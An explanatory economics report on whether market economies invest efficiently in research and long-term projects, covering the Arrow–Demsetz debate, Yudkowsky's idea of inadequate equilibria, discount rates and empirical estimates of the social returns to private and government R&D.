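# Do market economies allocate effort efficiently to long-term planning and to improving their own capacity?

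## The question and the standard of comparison

In a market economy, private people and firms make most of the decisions about what to produce and where to invest, and they coordinate through prices. Every real market economy also has a government that taxes, grants patents, pays for universities and runs a central bank. In this report, "market economy" means that whole mixture unless stated otherwise. Economists have disagreed for more than sixty years about whether such economies put enough effort into work that pays off late or mostly benefits someone else. Research is the standard example, but roads and power grids, preparation for rare disasters and the repair of bad institutions raise the same issue.

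A universal COVID-19 vaccine would protect against every variant, including those that have not yet appeared. Manufacturers now update their boosters after a new variant has begun to spread, and Omicron circulated for most of a year before a booster against it reached patients. In *Quantifying the Social Value of a Universal COVID-19 Vaccine*, Glennerster, Kelly and colleagues (2024) estimated the value of a universal vaccine to the United States by simulating the future of the pandemic 100,000 times. They counted only the deaths it would prevent, valued each at $13.5 million and discounted later benefits by 4 per cent a year. They found that a successful vaccine would be worth $2.6 trillion more than the boosters if new waves keep arriving at a constant rate, and $1.5 trillion more if waves nearly stop. Buying it for half the population would cost about $6.4 billion at the price in Pfizer's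 original contract. The journal version, *Quantifying the Social Value of a Universal COVID-19 Vaccine* (2024), gives a lower estimate of more than $900 billion, based on conservative assumptions about new variants. All these figures assume that a universal vaccine will work, which is not yet known. *Universal coronavirus vaccine clears first human safety trial*, in The Brighter Side of News, reports that one candidate proved safe in its first human trial, with 39 healthy adults, but that antibody levels were modest.

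A firm that made a vaccine would receive little of its social value. Patents let an innovator collect only part of an invention's value to others. Someone who takes a vaccine also protects the people nearby, but will not usually pay extra for their protection. Governments badly want a vaccine before it exists, but once a firm has paid to develop it, they come under pressure to force the price down. Firms that foresee this invest less. In *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics*, Glennerster, Che and colleagues put the price of a course of COVID-19 vaccine in 2022 at under $60 and its social value at about $6,200.

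Suppose a firm puts the chance of success at 20 per cent, expects $6.4 billion in sales if it succeeds, and must first spend $2 billion on research and trials. (The 20 per cent and the $2 billion are made up for illustration.) Its expected sales are $1.28 billion, so it would lose money on average, and a sensible board would turn the project down. The same gamble has an expected value to the country of about $300 billion, even on the $1.5 trillion estimate. Economists call the gain to whoever paid for an investment its private return, and the gain to everyone, including the investor, its social return.

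A gap between the value of a project to society and the reward for doing it causes harm when it stops or delays a project worth doing. People get more out of bread than they pay for it, but that doesn't mean bakers bake too little. Even for universal vaccines, the harm is a matter of degree, since laboratories already had dozens of candidates in development without any special reward. So the question is how much worthwhile long-term work an economy leaves undone, and what we should compare that amount with.

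The answer also matters for forecasting artificial intelligence (AI). An economy improves its own capacity, because firms and laboratories build tools that later firms and laboratories use. If it does this badly, because useful knowledge stays inside rival companies and long projects find no backers, a better-organised AI system might avoid those losses and overtake it. An AI would have less to gain from better organisation, and would need some other advantage, if the economy already does this about as well as anyone could. The long argument between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky over how suddenly AI could transform the world depended partly on this question.

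### What "efficient" means

An allocation of resources is Pareto efficient if no change could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. An economy in which one family owns nearly everything can be Pareto efficient, because any redistribution would hurt the family. The standard is also of little use for judging public projects, because almost any tax hurts somebody. Economists who weigh costs against benefits therefore tend to use a looser test. They add up everyone's gains and losses in money and check whether the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. The trillions in the vaccine study are a sum of this kind.

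The formal case for markets rests on the two welfare theorems, which concern a competitive equilibrium, a state in which everybody takes prices as given and supply matches demand. Arrow (1969), in *The Organization of Economic Activity*, stated the theorems with two conditions. The first is that markets are universal, meaning that everything that affects a person's welfare or a firm's output has a price at which people can trade it. The second is convexity, which roughly means that consumers prefer mixtures to extremes and that firms gain no great advantage from size.

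If markets are universal, any competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient. To prove this first theorem, suppose some other feasible allocation made Ann better off and nobody worse off. At market prices, Ann's new bundle of goods must cost more than her income, or she would have bought it already. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least what they spend now, or they could have afforded it with money to spare. So the new allocation costs more than everyone's combined income. But firms have already chosen the production plans worth the most at those prices, and all of that value becomes somebody's income. No feasible allocation can be worth more than that total income, so the better one does not exist.

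Adding convexity gives a second theorem, that a government can reach any Pareto-efficient allocation by redistributing what people start with and then letting them trade. Under these assumptions, a complaint about the market is a complaint about who owns what.

Both conditions are harder to meet for long-term investment. The goods in the theorems include goods at future dates, and Arrow pointed out that most of these cannot be traded on any existing market. A steelmaker cannot sell today the steel it will make in thirty years. Buyers do not know what they will need by then or what rival materials will exist, so none would offer a price that a seller would accept. Arrow thought that a market missing for this reason usually pointed to a failure in the markets for bearing risk, though he did not consider the lack of such a market inefficient in itself. Risk markets can fail because nobody can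 write a contract on an event that one party cannot observe, and because people with insurance take less care. A research contract that covers all costs whatever the result likewise weakens the contractor's incentive to take care.

Research also fits poorly with the assumption of convexity, because a discovery costs the same to make whether ten people use it or ten million. A firm that charged only the cost of each additional copy would never recover the cost of making the discovery. Arrow noted that a competitive equilibrium cannot exist where such advantages of scale are large relative to the whole economy.

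A spillover, or externality, is a benefit or harm that falls on people who were not party to an investment. A public good is something that many people can use at once without using it up, and from which it is hard to exclude those who do not pay. Knowledge usually has both properties unless a patent or secrecy intervenes. Arrow used the example of a lighthouse to show an obstacle to market provision that remains even when exclusion is easy. If only one ship is ever in range at a time, the keeper can switch off the light for a ship that has not paid. But with one seller and one buyer, there is no competition to settle the price, and haggling may cost more than the light is worth. A vaccine maker negotiating with a single government is in much the same position.

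None of this determines whether markets invest too little or too much. Part of an innovator's profit may come from its rivals and add nothing to society's total. Economists call this business stealing, and it can lead firms to spend too much on a line of research. Theorists have also shown that an economy with an endless series of overlapping generations can be inefficient because it saves too much, even with every market in place. Whether markets spend too little or too much on research overall has to be measured, and economists have tried many times to do so.

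### An ideal planner or a real alternative

The standard of comparison in much of this theory is the social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who knows what everyone wants and what every technology can do, and is limited only by physical scarcity. Arrow used a similar standard in a 1962 paper. He argued that private firms would spend too little on invention, and concluded that the best allocation would require the government, or some other agency outside the profit system, to pay for research.

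Demsetz (1969), in *Information and Efficiency*, called this way of reasoning the "nirvana approach", and the name stuck. He objected that Arrow had found flaws in the market and favored government without examining government. A flaw in the market does not show that a government agency would do better, because the agency will have flaws of its own that also need examining. Demsetz proposed comparing real institutions with each other.

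The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023), a sympathetic account from a free-market think tank, sets out the rest of Demsetz's argument with long quotations. Arrow had held that inventors needed a way to pass their risks to people more willing to bear them, through contracts that pay out only if a specified event occurs, and that the real economy had no markets in such contracts. Demsetz answered that some existed, and that if the others would cost more to run than they would save, their absence was no more wasteful than leaving iron ore in the ground when it costs too much to dig out. He treated the other obstacles the same way. If people dislike risk, he argued, the definition of efficiency should take that into account, since a remedy that works only on people who do not mind risk would not work on them. He likewise counted carelessness among the insured as a cost of providing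 insurance. He added that officials also dislike risk, above all the risk of losing an election.

According to Econlib's *Harold Demsetz*, Demsetz granted that an ideal intervention might improve on the market and said only that Arrow had not shown that an actual one would. His admirers sometimes go further. Demsetz wrote "let me suppose" that the missing contracts cost more than they were worth, but the Fraser Institute chapter treats this supposition as a finding and calls the missing markets a success. That conclusion is premature. The Chicago Board Options Exchange, as the same chapter notes, opened in 1973, only four years after Demsetz's paper. The cost of running such an exchange may have just fallen, or the opportunity may have existed for years without anyone taking it. If we assume that whatever is missing must have been too expensive, we can't tell these cases apart, and no economy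 could ever be called inefficient.

The solution is to compare the market with a specific alternative that faces the same limits. Arrow himself did this in 1969, using the example of an insurer that cannot tell customers with good prospects from customers with bad ones. The insurer charges everyone the same premium, so the good risks buy less cover, claims turn out worse than it expected, and the premium rises. Compulsory insurance would also be inefficient, because it would ignore real differences in what people want. Arrow argued that nobody can say in advance which of the two is better. Later economists generalized the idea under the name of constrained efficiency. A market outcome is constrained efficient if a government that knows no more than the market participants could not improve it, for example with a tax or a subsidy. Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz proved in 1986 that where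 information is imperfect or markets are missing, such a government usually could improve the outcome in principle. But an elected government might not choose the right tax, so Demsetz's objection still applies there. Arrow would probably have agreed. He wrote that the gain from replacing the market with another system has to be weighed against the extra costs of running that system, and he described elected politicians as agents only loosely tied to their voters.

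The vaccine example meets this harder standard on paper. Glennerster and colleagues proposed an advance market commitment, a binding promise to buy a vaccine at a set price if someone develops one that meets an agreed standard. Their comparison does not assume a planner who already knows which candidate will work, and the funder pays nothing if every candidate fails. Even if the full $6.4 billion is counted as a cost, the programme would break even by raising the chance of success by less than half a percentage point on the $1.5 trillion estimate, or by about 0.7 of a point on the journal version's $900 billion. In an earlier case, a pneumococcal vaccine with such a commitment reached wide distribution five years faster than a rotavirus vaccine without one, although a single pair of vaccines is weak evidence.

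Demsetz would ask whether a real government makes such promises and keeps them. The United States had made none for a universal COVID-19 vaccine when the study came out. In 2025 its health department cut funding for pandemic flu vaccines that use messenger RNA, the technology behind two of the main COVID-19 vaccines, HealthDay reported in *Moderna Starts Large Bird Flu Study Despite Earlier HHS Funding Loss* (2026). The department said that such vaccines protect poorly against viruses that mutate and that it had better uses for the money. Moderna then got up to $54.3 million from an international coalition and went ahead with its trial. Whether or not the decision was right, a firm planning ten years ahead has to allow for such reversals, which the imaginary planner never makes. They are also failures of the mixed economy as a whole, so a critic who blames "the market" for a missing vaccine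 has to decide whether that includes the government.

### Efficient, inexploitable, adequate

In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Yudkowsky asked whether an outsider who thinks an expert institution is making a mistake should assume that the institution knows better. He answered by distinguishing three conditions that people tend to treat as one.

Financial economists call a price efficient if an observer cannot predict the average direction of its next move. Share prices come close to this for nearly everyone, because anyone who could predict a rise would buy until the price had risen. This differs from Pareto efficiency. A vaccine company's share price may be an excellent forecast of its profits even if the company declines to develop the vaccine that would save the most lives. Investors in that case have judged the private return correctly but have no financial incentive to judge the social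 return.

A situation is inexploitable if no outsider can profit by correcting an error in it, even an obvious one. Yudkowsky's example is a boom town where 20,000 optimists compete for 10,000 houses. Thousands of shrewd investors may know that prices will fall, but they can't borrow a house, sell it and buy it back later, as traders do with shares. They can only stay away, and the optimists go on setting the price. Investors can correct prices that are too low by buying houses, so only overpricing persists. Fees can also make a situation inexploitable. During the 2016 US election, Hillary Clinton's chances stood at 60 per cent on one betting market and 80 per cent on a larger one. Yudkowsky looked into betting on the difference and found that after fees, taxes and an $850 limit he could expect to make about $30.

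A system is adequate if it leaves no large and cheap improvement undone. The standard has to be stated in numbers, because a health system might be adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 and inadequate at saving them for $10 million. To show how a system full of able people can be inadequate, Yudkowsky described a field of research in which every project needs both a scientist and a funder. The scientists will take up any project that yields two citations per day of work, and the funders will pay for any that brings them enough prestige. A project that would save many lives but bring neither citations nor prestige goes undone, though everyone can see it. One altruistic scientist or funder does not change this, because the scientist still needs a funder and the funder still needs a scientist. The common objection to a new idea, that somebody would already have done it if it worked, is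 sound only where somebody stood to gain from doing it.

Yudkowsky's main example from public policy was the Bank of Japan. In a paper on how fast AI might improve itself, he had wanted a growth rate for a typical advanced economy, and he left Japan out because he thought its central bank was creating far too little money. A friend asked how he could claim to know better than the Bank. Part of his answer was that although trillions of dollars of output might be at stake, nobody could take over the Bank's job and keep a share of the gain from doing it properly, so the error, if it was one, was inexploitable. Within a month the Bank had a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, who set out to double the money supply. Yudkowsky reported that real growth was then 2.3 per cent, after a downward trend, and took this as confirmation.

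Matthew Barnett's *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* (2023) argued that the figures do not support that claim. Japan's real output had not been falling before 2013, apart from the drop in the global recession. It grew by about 2 per cent in 2013, but Barnett could see no clear break in the trend after Kuroda took over the Bank of Japan. The Bank did not reach its goal of 2 per cent inflation in any lasting way until 2022, and a jump in prices in 2014 almost certainly came from a rise in sales tax. Barnett concluded only that the episode was weaker evidence than the book took it to be, not that the Bank had been wrong to create more money.

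The episode can confirm Yudkowsky's view only if Japan properly tried the policy he favoured. A defender could argue that it didn't, because a central bank that misses its inflation target for nine years has not loosened policy enough, and that may be right. The episode was also a weak test of his judgement as an outsider, because he was choosing between experts more than overruling them. Several eminent economists had criticised the Bank of Japan along the same lines, and he had taken his view from one of the critics, Scott Sumner.

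This weakens the example more than the argument about incentives. If nobody profits from correcting a mistake, the mistake could last, but this does not show that a mistake exists. To show that, an outsider needs evidence that the alternative would work if a real institution carried it out, which is the evidence Demsetz asked Arrow for.

### The discount rate

Even when a project's future benefits are known exactly, judging whether it is worthwhile requires deciding how much those benefits are worth today. The discount rate is the yearly rate used to reduce the value of a future benefit. At a rate *r*, a benefit *B* that arrives in *t* years has a present value of *B* / (1 + *r*)^*t*. Over 50 years, the choice of rate can matter more than most other assumptions. For example, $100 due in 50 years is worth about $37 today at a rate of 2 per cent, but only about $3 at 7 per cent.

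The usual way to derive a rate for society as a whole is the Ramsey rule, after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey:

*r* = *ρ* + *η* × *g*

Here *ρ* (rho) is impatience, the rate at which people or planners mark down later well-being simply because it is later, and *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person. The curvature of utility, *η* (eta), is how fast an extra dollar loses its usefulness as people get richer. An extra dollar does half as much good for someone with twice the income if *η* is 1, and a quarter as much if *η* is 2. When consumption grows at *g* per cent a year, the usefulness of an extra dollar falls by roughly *η* × *g* per cent a year, and impatience lowers its value by roughly another *ρ* per cent a year.

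This rule can produce both rates in the example without any absurd assumption. Impatience of 0.5 per cent, curvature of 1 and growth of 1.5 per cent give 2 per cent, while impatience of 3 per cent, curvature of 2 and growth of 2 per cent give 7 per cent. Growth can be forecast, if badly, but impatience is partly an ethical matter. Ramsey thought it indefensible for a society to care less about people because they live later. The opposing view is that a government should respect the impatience its citizens show when they save and borrow. The first welfare theorem does not help settle this dispute, because people not yet born buy and sell nothing, so an economy can satisfy every living trader and still leave later generations very little.

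Another argument for high discount rates does not depend on impatience. Suppose a project costs $10 and pays $100 in 50 years, a return of about 4.7 per cent a year. If other investments reliably earn 7 per cent, the same $10 would grow to about $295, and someone who cares only about the people of the future should prefer those investments. But market returns include a reward for bearing risk, so they are not fully reliable. The argument also assumes that somebody will keep the money invested for 50 years and then give it to the people whom the project would have helped, which few institutions can promise.

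### How a verdict flips

A larger version of the project would cost $10 million and bring $100 million in benefits to the public at large. No firm could charge for those benefits, so no firm would carry out the project. The table shows whether that outcome meets each of four standards. The third row assumes a government agency that cannot tell good projects from bad and has to pay for four to get one that works. In the last row, an improvement is "large and cheap" if it yields at least ten dollars of benefit for every dollar spent.

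| Standard | Benefit and cost in today's money | Is the economy at fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal planner, discounting at 2 per cent | $37 million for $10 million | Yes |
| Ideal planner, discounting at 7 per cent | $3 million for $10 million | No |
| Real agency, discounting at 2 per cent | $37 million for $40 million | No |
| Adequacy at ten to one, discounting at 2 per cent | 3.7 to one | No |

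The facts about the project are the same in every row, so two economists can agree on everything that happened and still disagree about whether the market failed. Many disputes over long-term investment are of this kind.

In some cases, the benefits exceed the costs by so much that the answer is the same under any of these standards. The universal vaccine, if it works, returns well over a hundred dollars for each dollar of its price, even on the $900 billion estimate. An agency could pay full price for twenty failures before each success, and the benefits would still far exceed its spending. The discount rate hardly matters either, because the benefits come fairly soon. Raising it from 4 to 7 per cent reduces the value of a life saved 22 years from now by less than half. Basic research whose uses are fifty years away has no such margin, so the choice of standard can change the answer.

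## Estimating whether research is underfunded

### Why firms may spend too little

Scientists do basic research to find out how something works, without a product in mind. In *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959), Richard Nelson explained why companies rarely pay for it. Nobody can predict which industry will find a use for a discovery, and it is often not the industry of the company that funded the work. That company can't easily sell the discovery either, because patents do not cover laws of nature and it doesn't know who the customers will be. For example, biologists who studied bacteria from Yellowstone's hot springs laid the basis for the gene-copying methods that the biotechnology industry now depends on, but that industry did not exist to fund them when they began. Nelson expected large firms with many lines of business to do somewhat more basic research than others,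 because an unexpected discovery is more likely to be useful somewhere in the company.

In the 1962 paper that Demsetz attacked, Arrow applied a similar argument to invention in general. Buyers need to see an idea to judge its value, but once they have seen it, they no longer need to pay the inventor for it. A patent partly solves this problem by letting the inventor charge for use of the idea. But an extra user costs nothing, so any price excludes some people who would have benefited. Arrow expected underinvestment to be worst in basic research.

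### Why firms may spend too much

Business stealing can make a wasteful project profitable. In an invented example, a company sells a patented drug and earns $500 million a year above the cost of making it. A competitor develops a version that patients value slightly more, by $20 million a year in total, and takes over the market. The competitor now earns roughly $500 million a year, but society is only $20 million a year better off, because the first company has lost what the competitor gained. If the research cost the equivalent of $100 million a year, it was very profitable for the competitor but a waste for society. Arrow had noticed that a monopolist, by contrast, has little reason to replace its own product, because it would be taking business from itself.

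Races between researchers add to the waste. If a patent is worth $1 billion and each attempt costs $100 million, ten equally good laboratories can enter before the average entrant starts to lose money, and together they spend the whole billion. The extra attempts bring the invention forward and raise the chance that somebody succeeds, but ten laboratories will seldom produce it ten times as fast as one. Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, point out that university teams also race each other to the same experimental result. They raise the possibility that today's researchers take the easy discoveries and leave the hard ones to their successors, and research has in fact become less productive over time.

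Economists have tried in several ways to measure how these forces balance out.

### One invention at a time

The oldest method is to pick an invention, add up what people spent on developing it and compare the total with what the invention was worth. Zvi Griliches did this for hybrid corn in 1958. He counted several decades of research costs, and for the benefit he took the extra corn that farmers harvested, minus the cost of any extra inputs. With a discount rate of 10 per cent, he arrived at a benefit of at least $7 for every dollar of research. Jones and Summers, who review this literature, translate that into an internal rate of return of at least 35 to 40 per cent. (The internal rate of return is the discount rate at which the benefits would only just cover the costs.)

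Edwin Mansfield and colleagues applied the method to industry in 1977. Across 17 innovations, the median return was about 56 per cent a year for society and about 25 per cent for the innovating firm. Adding a second study from 1980 brings the number of industrial innovations to 37 and the median social return to 71 per cent.

Economists tend to choose successes such as hybrid corn for case studies and rarely study failures, although most attempts at innovation fail. If nine other crop programmes had each cost as much as hybrid corn and produced nothing, the $7 return would fall to 70 cents across all ten. Case studies also leave out some of the largest successes, because nobody can list everything that followed from electricity or the laser. The bias could therefore go in either direction, and there is no way to correct for it using case studies alone.

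William Nordhaus avoided the selection problem by looking at the whole American business sector. He reasoned that if innovators kept most of the value they created, their profits would rise well above the normal return on capital whenever productivity grew quickly. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), he compared profits with productivity growth from 1948 to 2001 and estimated that innovators kept about 2.2 per cent of the total gain from their innovations. Consumers got nearly all the rest, mostly through lower prices.

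That figure does not prove that research is badly underfunded, though economists often quote it as proof. It depends on attributing all productivity growth to innovators, including any that came from public laboratories, foreign inventions or better schooling. And a firm that keeps 2 per cent of an enormous gain may still have good reason to do the research. To find a shortfall, we need to know about research that firms did not do, or nearly did not do.

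### Neighbours and rivals

A newer method compares firms using a regression, which estimates how much a firm's output depends on each of several factors, including its own research and other firms' research. The coefficient on its own research gives the private return, which most studies put at 20 to 30 per cent. The coefficient on other firms' research should give the spillover, but estimates range from large to zero.

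One reason is that other firms' research produces both knowledge that a firm can borrow and better products that take away its customers. Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen separated these effects in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (2013). They measured how close two firms are in technology by comparing the fields in which they patent, and how close they are in the market by comparing what they sell. The two measures often differ. In their data, IBM, Apple, Motorola and Intel all patented in similar fields, but IBM competed with Apple in personal computers while Motorola competed with Intel in chips. Intel could therefore learn from IBM's research without losing sales to IBM.

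The other problem was that when a technology becomes promising, all the firms in the field spend more on research and grow, so each seems to benefit from the others' spending. Bloom and his co-authors used changes in federal and state tax breaks, which made research cheaper for some firms than for others for reasons unrelated to the technology. Firms whose tax costs fell did more research. Firms working on similar technologies then became more productive, while firms selling competing products lost value. After subtracting the business taken from rivals, Bloom and his co-authors estimated a social return of 55 per cent and a private return of 21 per cent, which implies that knowledge spillovers outweigh business stealing.

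Brian Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen later extended the data to 2015 in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?* (2019). They found a social return of about 58 per cent, compared with a private return of about 14 per cent. Spillovers rose during the internet boom, then fell back to about their 1980s level.

This is the best evidence on research by companies because it concerns the extra research that firms do when research gets slightly cheaper, which is what a policy would change. But it covers only spillovers between the firms in the sample, so it leaves out a university discovery that creates an industry twenty years later.

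### A ratio for the whole economy

Jones and Summers took the opposite approach and drew the boundary around everything. Imagine that a country stopped all research for one year and then resumed exactly where it had left off. It would save a year's research spending. It would also reach every later level of income a year late, so in each future year it would be poorer by one year's growth. Comparing the loss with the saving gives the benefit of a dollar of research:

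benefit per dollar = (*g* / *r*) / (*x* / *y*)

Here *g* is the yearly growth of income per person, *r* is the discount rate, *x* is research spending and *y* is national income. For the United States, Jones and Summers used growth of 1.8 per cent, a discount rate of 5 per cent and a research share of 2.7 per cent. Dividing 0.018 by 0.05 gives 0.36, so a permanent gain of 1.8 per cent is worth 36 per cent of one year's income today. Dividing 0.36 by 0.027 gives 13.3. On average, then, a dollar of research produces $13.30 of benefit. (Future incomes will be larger, which makes the loss from a pause bigger, but future research budgets will be larger too and the pause postpones them all. The two effects cancel.)

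The internal rate of return is *g* divided by the research share, or 67 per cent. Because this return is so high, the choice of discount rate matters much less here than it does for a project fifty years away, where it can decide whether the project is worthwhile. The benefit per dollar spent is $66.70 at a discount rate of 1 per cent and still $6.70 at 10 per cent.

One advantage of the method is that it counts the cost of failed projects, because *x* includes all research spending. Business that one firm takes from another doesn't affect the result, because the gain and loss cancel in national income. The method also counts the effects of basic research, however long they take to appear. But it relies on a very strong assumption, that income per person would not grow at all without research. Jones and Summers tested several ways of weakening this assumption. The last row of the table is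 simple arithmetic on their baseline.

| Change to the baseline | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|
| None | $13.30 |
| Benefits arrive after 10 years | $8.10 |
| Benefits arrive after 20 years | $4.90 |
| Net private investment counts as a cost | $5.30 |
| All investment that raises capital per person counts as a cost | $4.00 |
| Half of growth owes nothing to research | $6.70 |

The delay matters because most inventions take time to reach the market. About 63 per cent of American research spending goes on developing particular products, which takes around three years to pay off, while 17 per cent goes on basic research, which may take twenty. Jones and Summers got an average of 6.5 years, weighted by spending, so the ten-year row is cautious. The investment rows include the cost of putting inventions to use, such as building a factory to make a better microprocessor. This is the largest correction,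 because the investment costs more than twice as much as the research.

The last row addresses the assumption that research causes all growth. Workers sometimes get better at a job without research or new equipment, as at an ironworks in Horndal, Sweden, where productivity kept rising without any apparent investment. Growth may also come from better management or more schooling. The ratio falls in proportion to the share of growth that research did not cause. On the baseline, research would still pay for itself if it caused only 7.5 per cent of growth. If capital costs are included, it would have to cause 25 per cent.

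Jones and Summers conclude that it is hard to get the average return below $4, but their own corrections can do so. They suggest that a sceptic might both count the capital costs and assume that half of growth needed no investment, which gives $2. That is still a good return, but far below $13.30.

Other errors make the estimate too low. Official statistics probably understate growth because they miss some of the improvement in the quality of goods, and correcting for a moderate bias would raise the baseline to about $18. National income also leaves out the value of living longer, which is one of the main goals of medical research. Jones and Summers take $5 as a conservative average and think $10 or $20 is quite possible.

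Some American growth also comes from research done abroad. To account for this, Jones and Summers repeat the calculation for the rich countries of the OECD together, and get an even higher ratio. But they assume that growth per person has been 3.5 per cent a year since 2000, well above most measures of those countries' growth after inflation, so the American figure is safer to rely on.

### The return on the next dollar

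The ratio is an average over all research, but a government deciding whether to spend more needs to know the return on the next dollar. If laboratories do the best projects first, the next dollar will fund a project that is worse than average. In principle, an economy could have an average return of $13 and still be spending exactly the right amount, if the last project it funded only just broke even.

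To estimate the difference, Jones and Summers used a standard model of growth:

productivity growth = *δ* × *A*^(*θ* − 1) × *L*^*σ*

*A* is the level of productivity, *L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is a constant. The exponent *σ* (sigma) is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent. If *σ* is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the flow of new ideas. If it is lower, they increasingly get in each other's way or repeat each other's work. The other exponent, *θ* (theta), is positive if past discoveries make new ones easier and negative if they make them harder. In this model, the return on the next dollar is the average return multiplied by

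*σ* / (1 + (*σ* − *θ*) × *g* / *r*)

Nobody knows either exponent, but growth rates limit which pairs of values are possible. The research workforce has grown by about 2 per cent a year (Jones and Summers use the growth of the whole labour force) while income per person grew by 1.8 per cent, and the model reproduces this only if *σ* equals 0.9 × (1 − *θ*). If past discoveries neither help nor hinder new ones, *θ* is 0 and *σ* is 0.9. The multiplier is then 0.9 / 1.324, or 0.68, and the next dollar returns about $9. At the pessimistic end of their range, *σ* is 0.23, so doubling the research effort would raise the output of ideas by only 17 per cent. Even then the next dollar returns $3.70, because each discovery helps a great deal with later ones.

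Under pessimistic assumptions throughout, with a ten-year delay, half of growth unrelated to research and the lowest multiplier, a dollar of research returns 13.3 × 0.61 × 0.5 × 0.28, or about $1.14. Including the cost of the new equipment would lower that to slightly below a dollar. It seems unlikely that all of these assumptions hold at once, but the economy-wide ratio alone isn't enough to prove that more research would return more than it costs.

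How firms choose projects gives a better reason to expect a high return on the next dollar. A firm stops when the next project would no longer be profitable for it. It ignores spillovers, so there is no reason to expect them to run out at the same point. If spillovers are unrelated to private profit, the project that a firm only just rejects will have as large a spillover, on average, as the ones it accepts. People who fund innovation are also poor at ranking projects. A study of one prominent venture capital firm found that the partners' first scores for start-ups predicted almost nothing about the start-ups' later performance. If funders can't tell the best projects from the rest, the return on the next one should be close to average.

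That argument would fail if the rejected projects were mostly imitations that mainly take customers from other firms. The tax-break study is evidence against this for American companies, because the extra research that firms did when it became cheaper still had a social return well above the private one. In 1998, Charles Jones and John Williams combined estimates of this kind with growth theory and concluded that the best level of research spending was two to four times the actual level.

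### Government research

Governments spend a larger share of their research budgets on basic science than companies do, so the return on their research could be quite different. That return is also harder to measure, because Congress may raise research budgets when the economy is doing well or when a technology looks promising, and productivity would have grown at those times even without the extra money.

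*The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) uses the legislative history of research budgets at five agencies since the Second World War to identify large changes that Congress made for reasons unrelated to the state of the economy. One example is the huge increase in spending on space technology prompted by rivalry with the Soviet Union. Fieldhouse and Mertens borrowed this approach from a 1989 study of interest rates, as Clancy explains in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*. They then tracked productivity in the business sector over the 15 years after each change.

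Civilian research had a large but slow effect on productivity. Research capital is the sum of past research spending, with older work marked down as it goes out of date. When a change in budgets raised the government's stock of it by 1 per cent, productivity was eventually about 0.2 per cent higher, with the clearest gains after 8 to 15 years. Some of the gain came indirectly, because states and cities also built more schools, universities and roads. Excluding that part, the same 1 per cent increase raised productivity by 0.11 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.09 to 0.15.

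A short calculation converts the elasticity into a rate of return. Government research capital has averaged about 6.6 per cent of national income since the war, so raising it by 1 per cent costs 0.066 per cent of income. If that raises output by 0.11 per cent, each extra dollar of capital yields about $1.67 of extra output a year. Fieldhouse and Mertens, using more careful methods, estimate the return at 140 to 210 per cent a year.

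Such high returns are a reason for suspicion, and part of the evidence is weaker than the narrow interval suggests. Most of the extra money in the episodes studied went to NASA, so the result depends heavily on one unusual programme. Leaving NASA out gives the same central estimate but a wider interval, 0.08 to 0.20. If the effect of defence research is also estimated separately, the interval widens to include zero and large negative numbers. However, using every budget change, whatever its motive, makes little difference to the main result. Either selecting changes by motive was not very important, or it failed to remove the bias. The first seems more likely because the study also controls for earlier economic conditions.

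The estimates for defence research were mostly negative, but far too imprecise to support a clear conclusion. A lower return would make sense, because the military keeps much of its work secret and spends most of the money on developing weapons. From 1956 to 2020, about 86 per cent of defence research spending went to development and only 3 per cent to basic research.

In *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2025) checked whether such high returns are compatible with the other estimates. Companies paid for 54.1 per cent of American research over the period and government for 45.9 per cent. If all research returns 67 per cent on average, as Jones and Summers calculated, and company research returns 55 per cent, then government research must return 81 per cent. If civilian government research returns 171 per cent, their preferred estimate, then defence research must return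 just under 10 per cent. So the estimates can be compatible, but the 67 per cent figure assumes that research causes all growth. If research caused only three-quarters of growth, the return on all research would be 50 per cent, and the implied return on government research would fall from 81 per cent to 44.

The rates also can't be compared directly. The 67 per cent is a gain that lasts forever, while the 55 and 171 per cent are yearly gains from a stock of knowledge that loses value as it ages, by about 16 per cent a year in the government study. Dividing the yearly gain by the discount rate plus the rate of ageing gives the total benefit per dollar. With a discount rate of 5 per cent and ageing of 16 per cent for both, a dollar of company research yields about $2.60 and a dollar of civilian government research about $8.10, before any allowance for delay. The largest percentage in this literature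 therefore implies a smaller total benefit than the $13.30 of Jones and Summers.

These figures come close to the comparison Demsetz asked for, because they reflect what actual agencies achieved, with their committees, failures and congressional politics included. For civilian research, the figures are well above the cost. They do not show that all spending labelled research is worthwhile. The Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment*, a review of recent evidence, still finds little consensus on how large the benefits are.

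Even a well-run national government has a reason to spend too little on research, because some of the benefit goes to other countries. *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth* (De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues, 2026) tracks productivity in 69 other economies after changes in American research budgets. It estimates that the return to the world is about twice the return to the United States, with most of the foreign gains outside the rich countries. An increase worth 1 per cent of federal research capital raised foreign productivity by about 1 per cent after 12 years. That is several times the domestic effect that Fieldhouse and Mertens found. The two studies scale their budget changes differently, but the result still needs confirmation. If it is even roughly right, Americans receive only about half the benefit of research that they fund in full.

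### What patents, tax credits and public money change

Economists measured all these returns in countries that already had patents, tax breaks and public laboratories. The gap between 55 and 21 per cent is what remained with American policy in place, and there is no good estimate of how large it would be without any policy.

Patents do most for products that are easy to describe and costly to copy without permission, such as drugs. They do little for basic science. They also reward business stealing as much as real improvement, and they keep prices high while they last. Because a patent runs from the date of filing, a drug that needs long trials gets fewer years of patent-protected sales, which seems to discourage some cancer research. A longer patent would raise the private return, but it would worsen all of these problems except the last.

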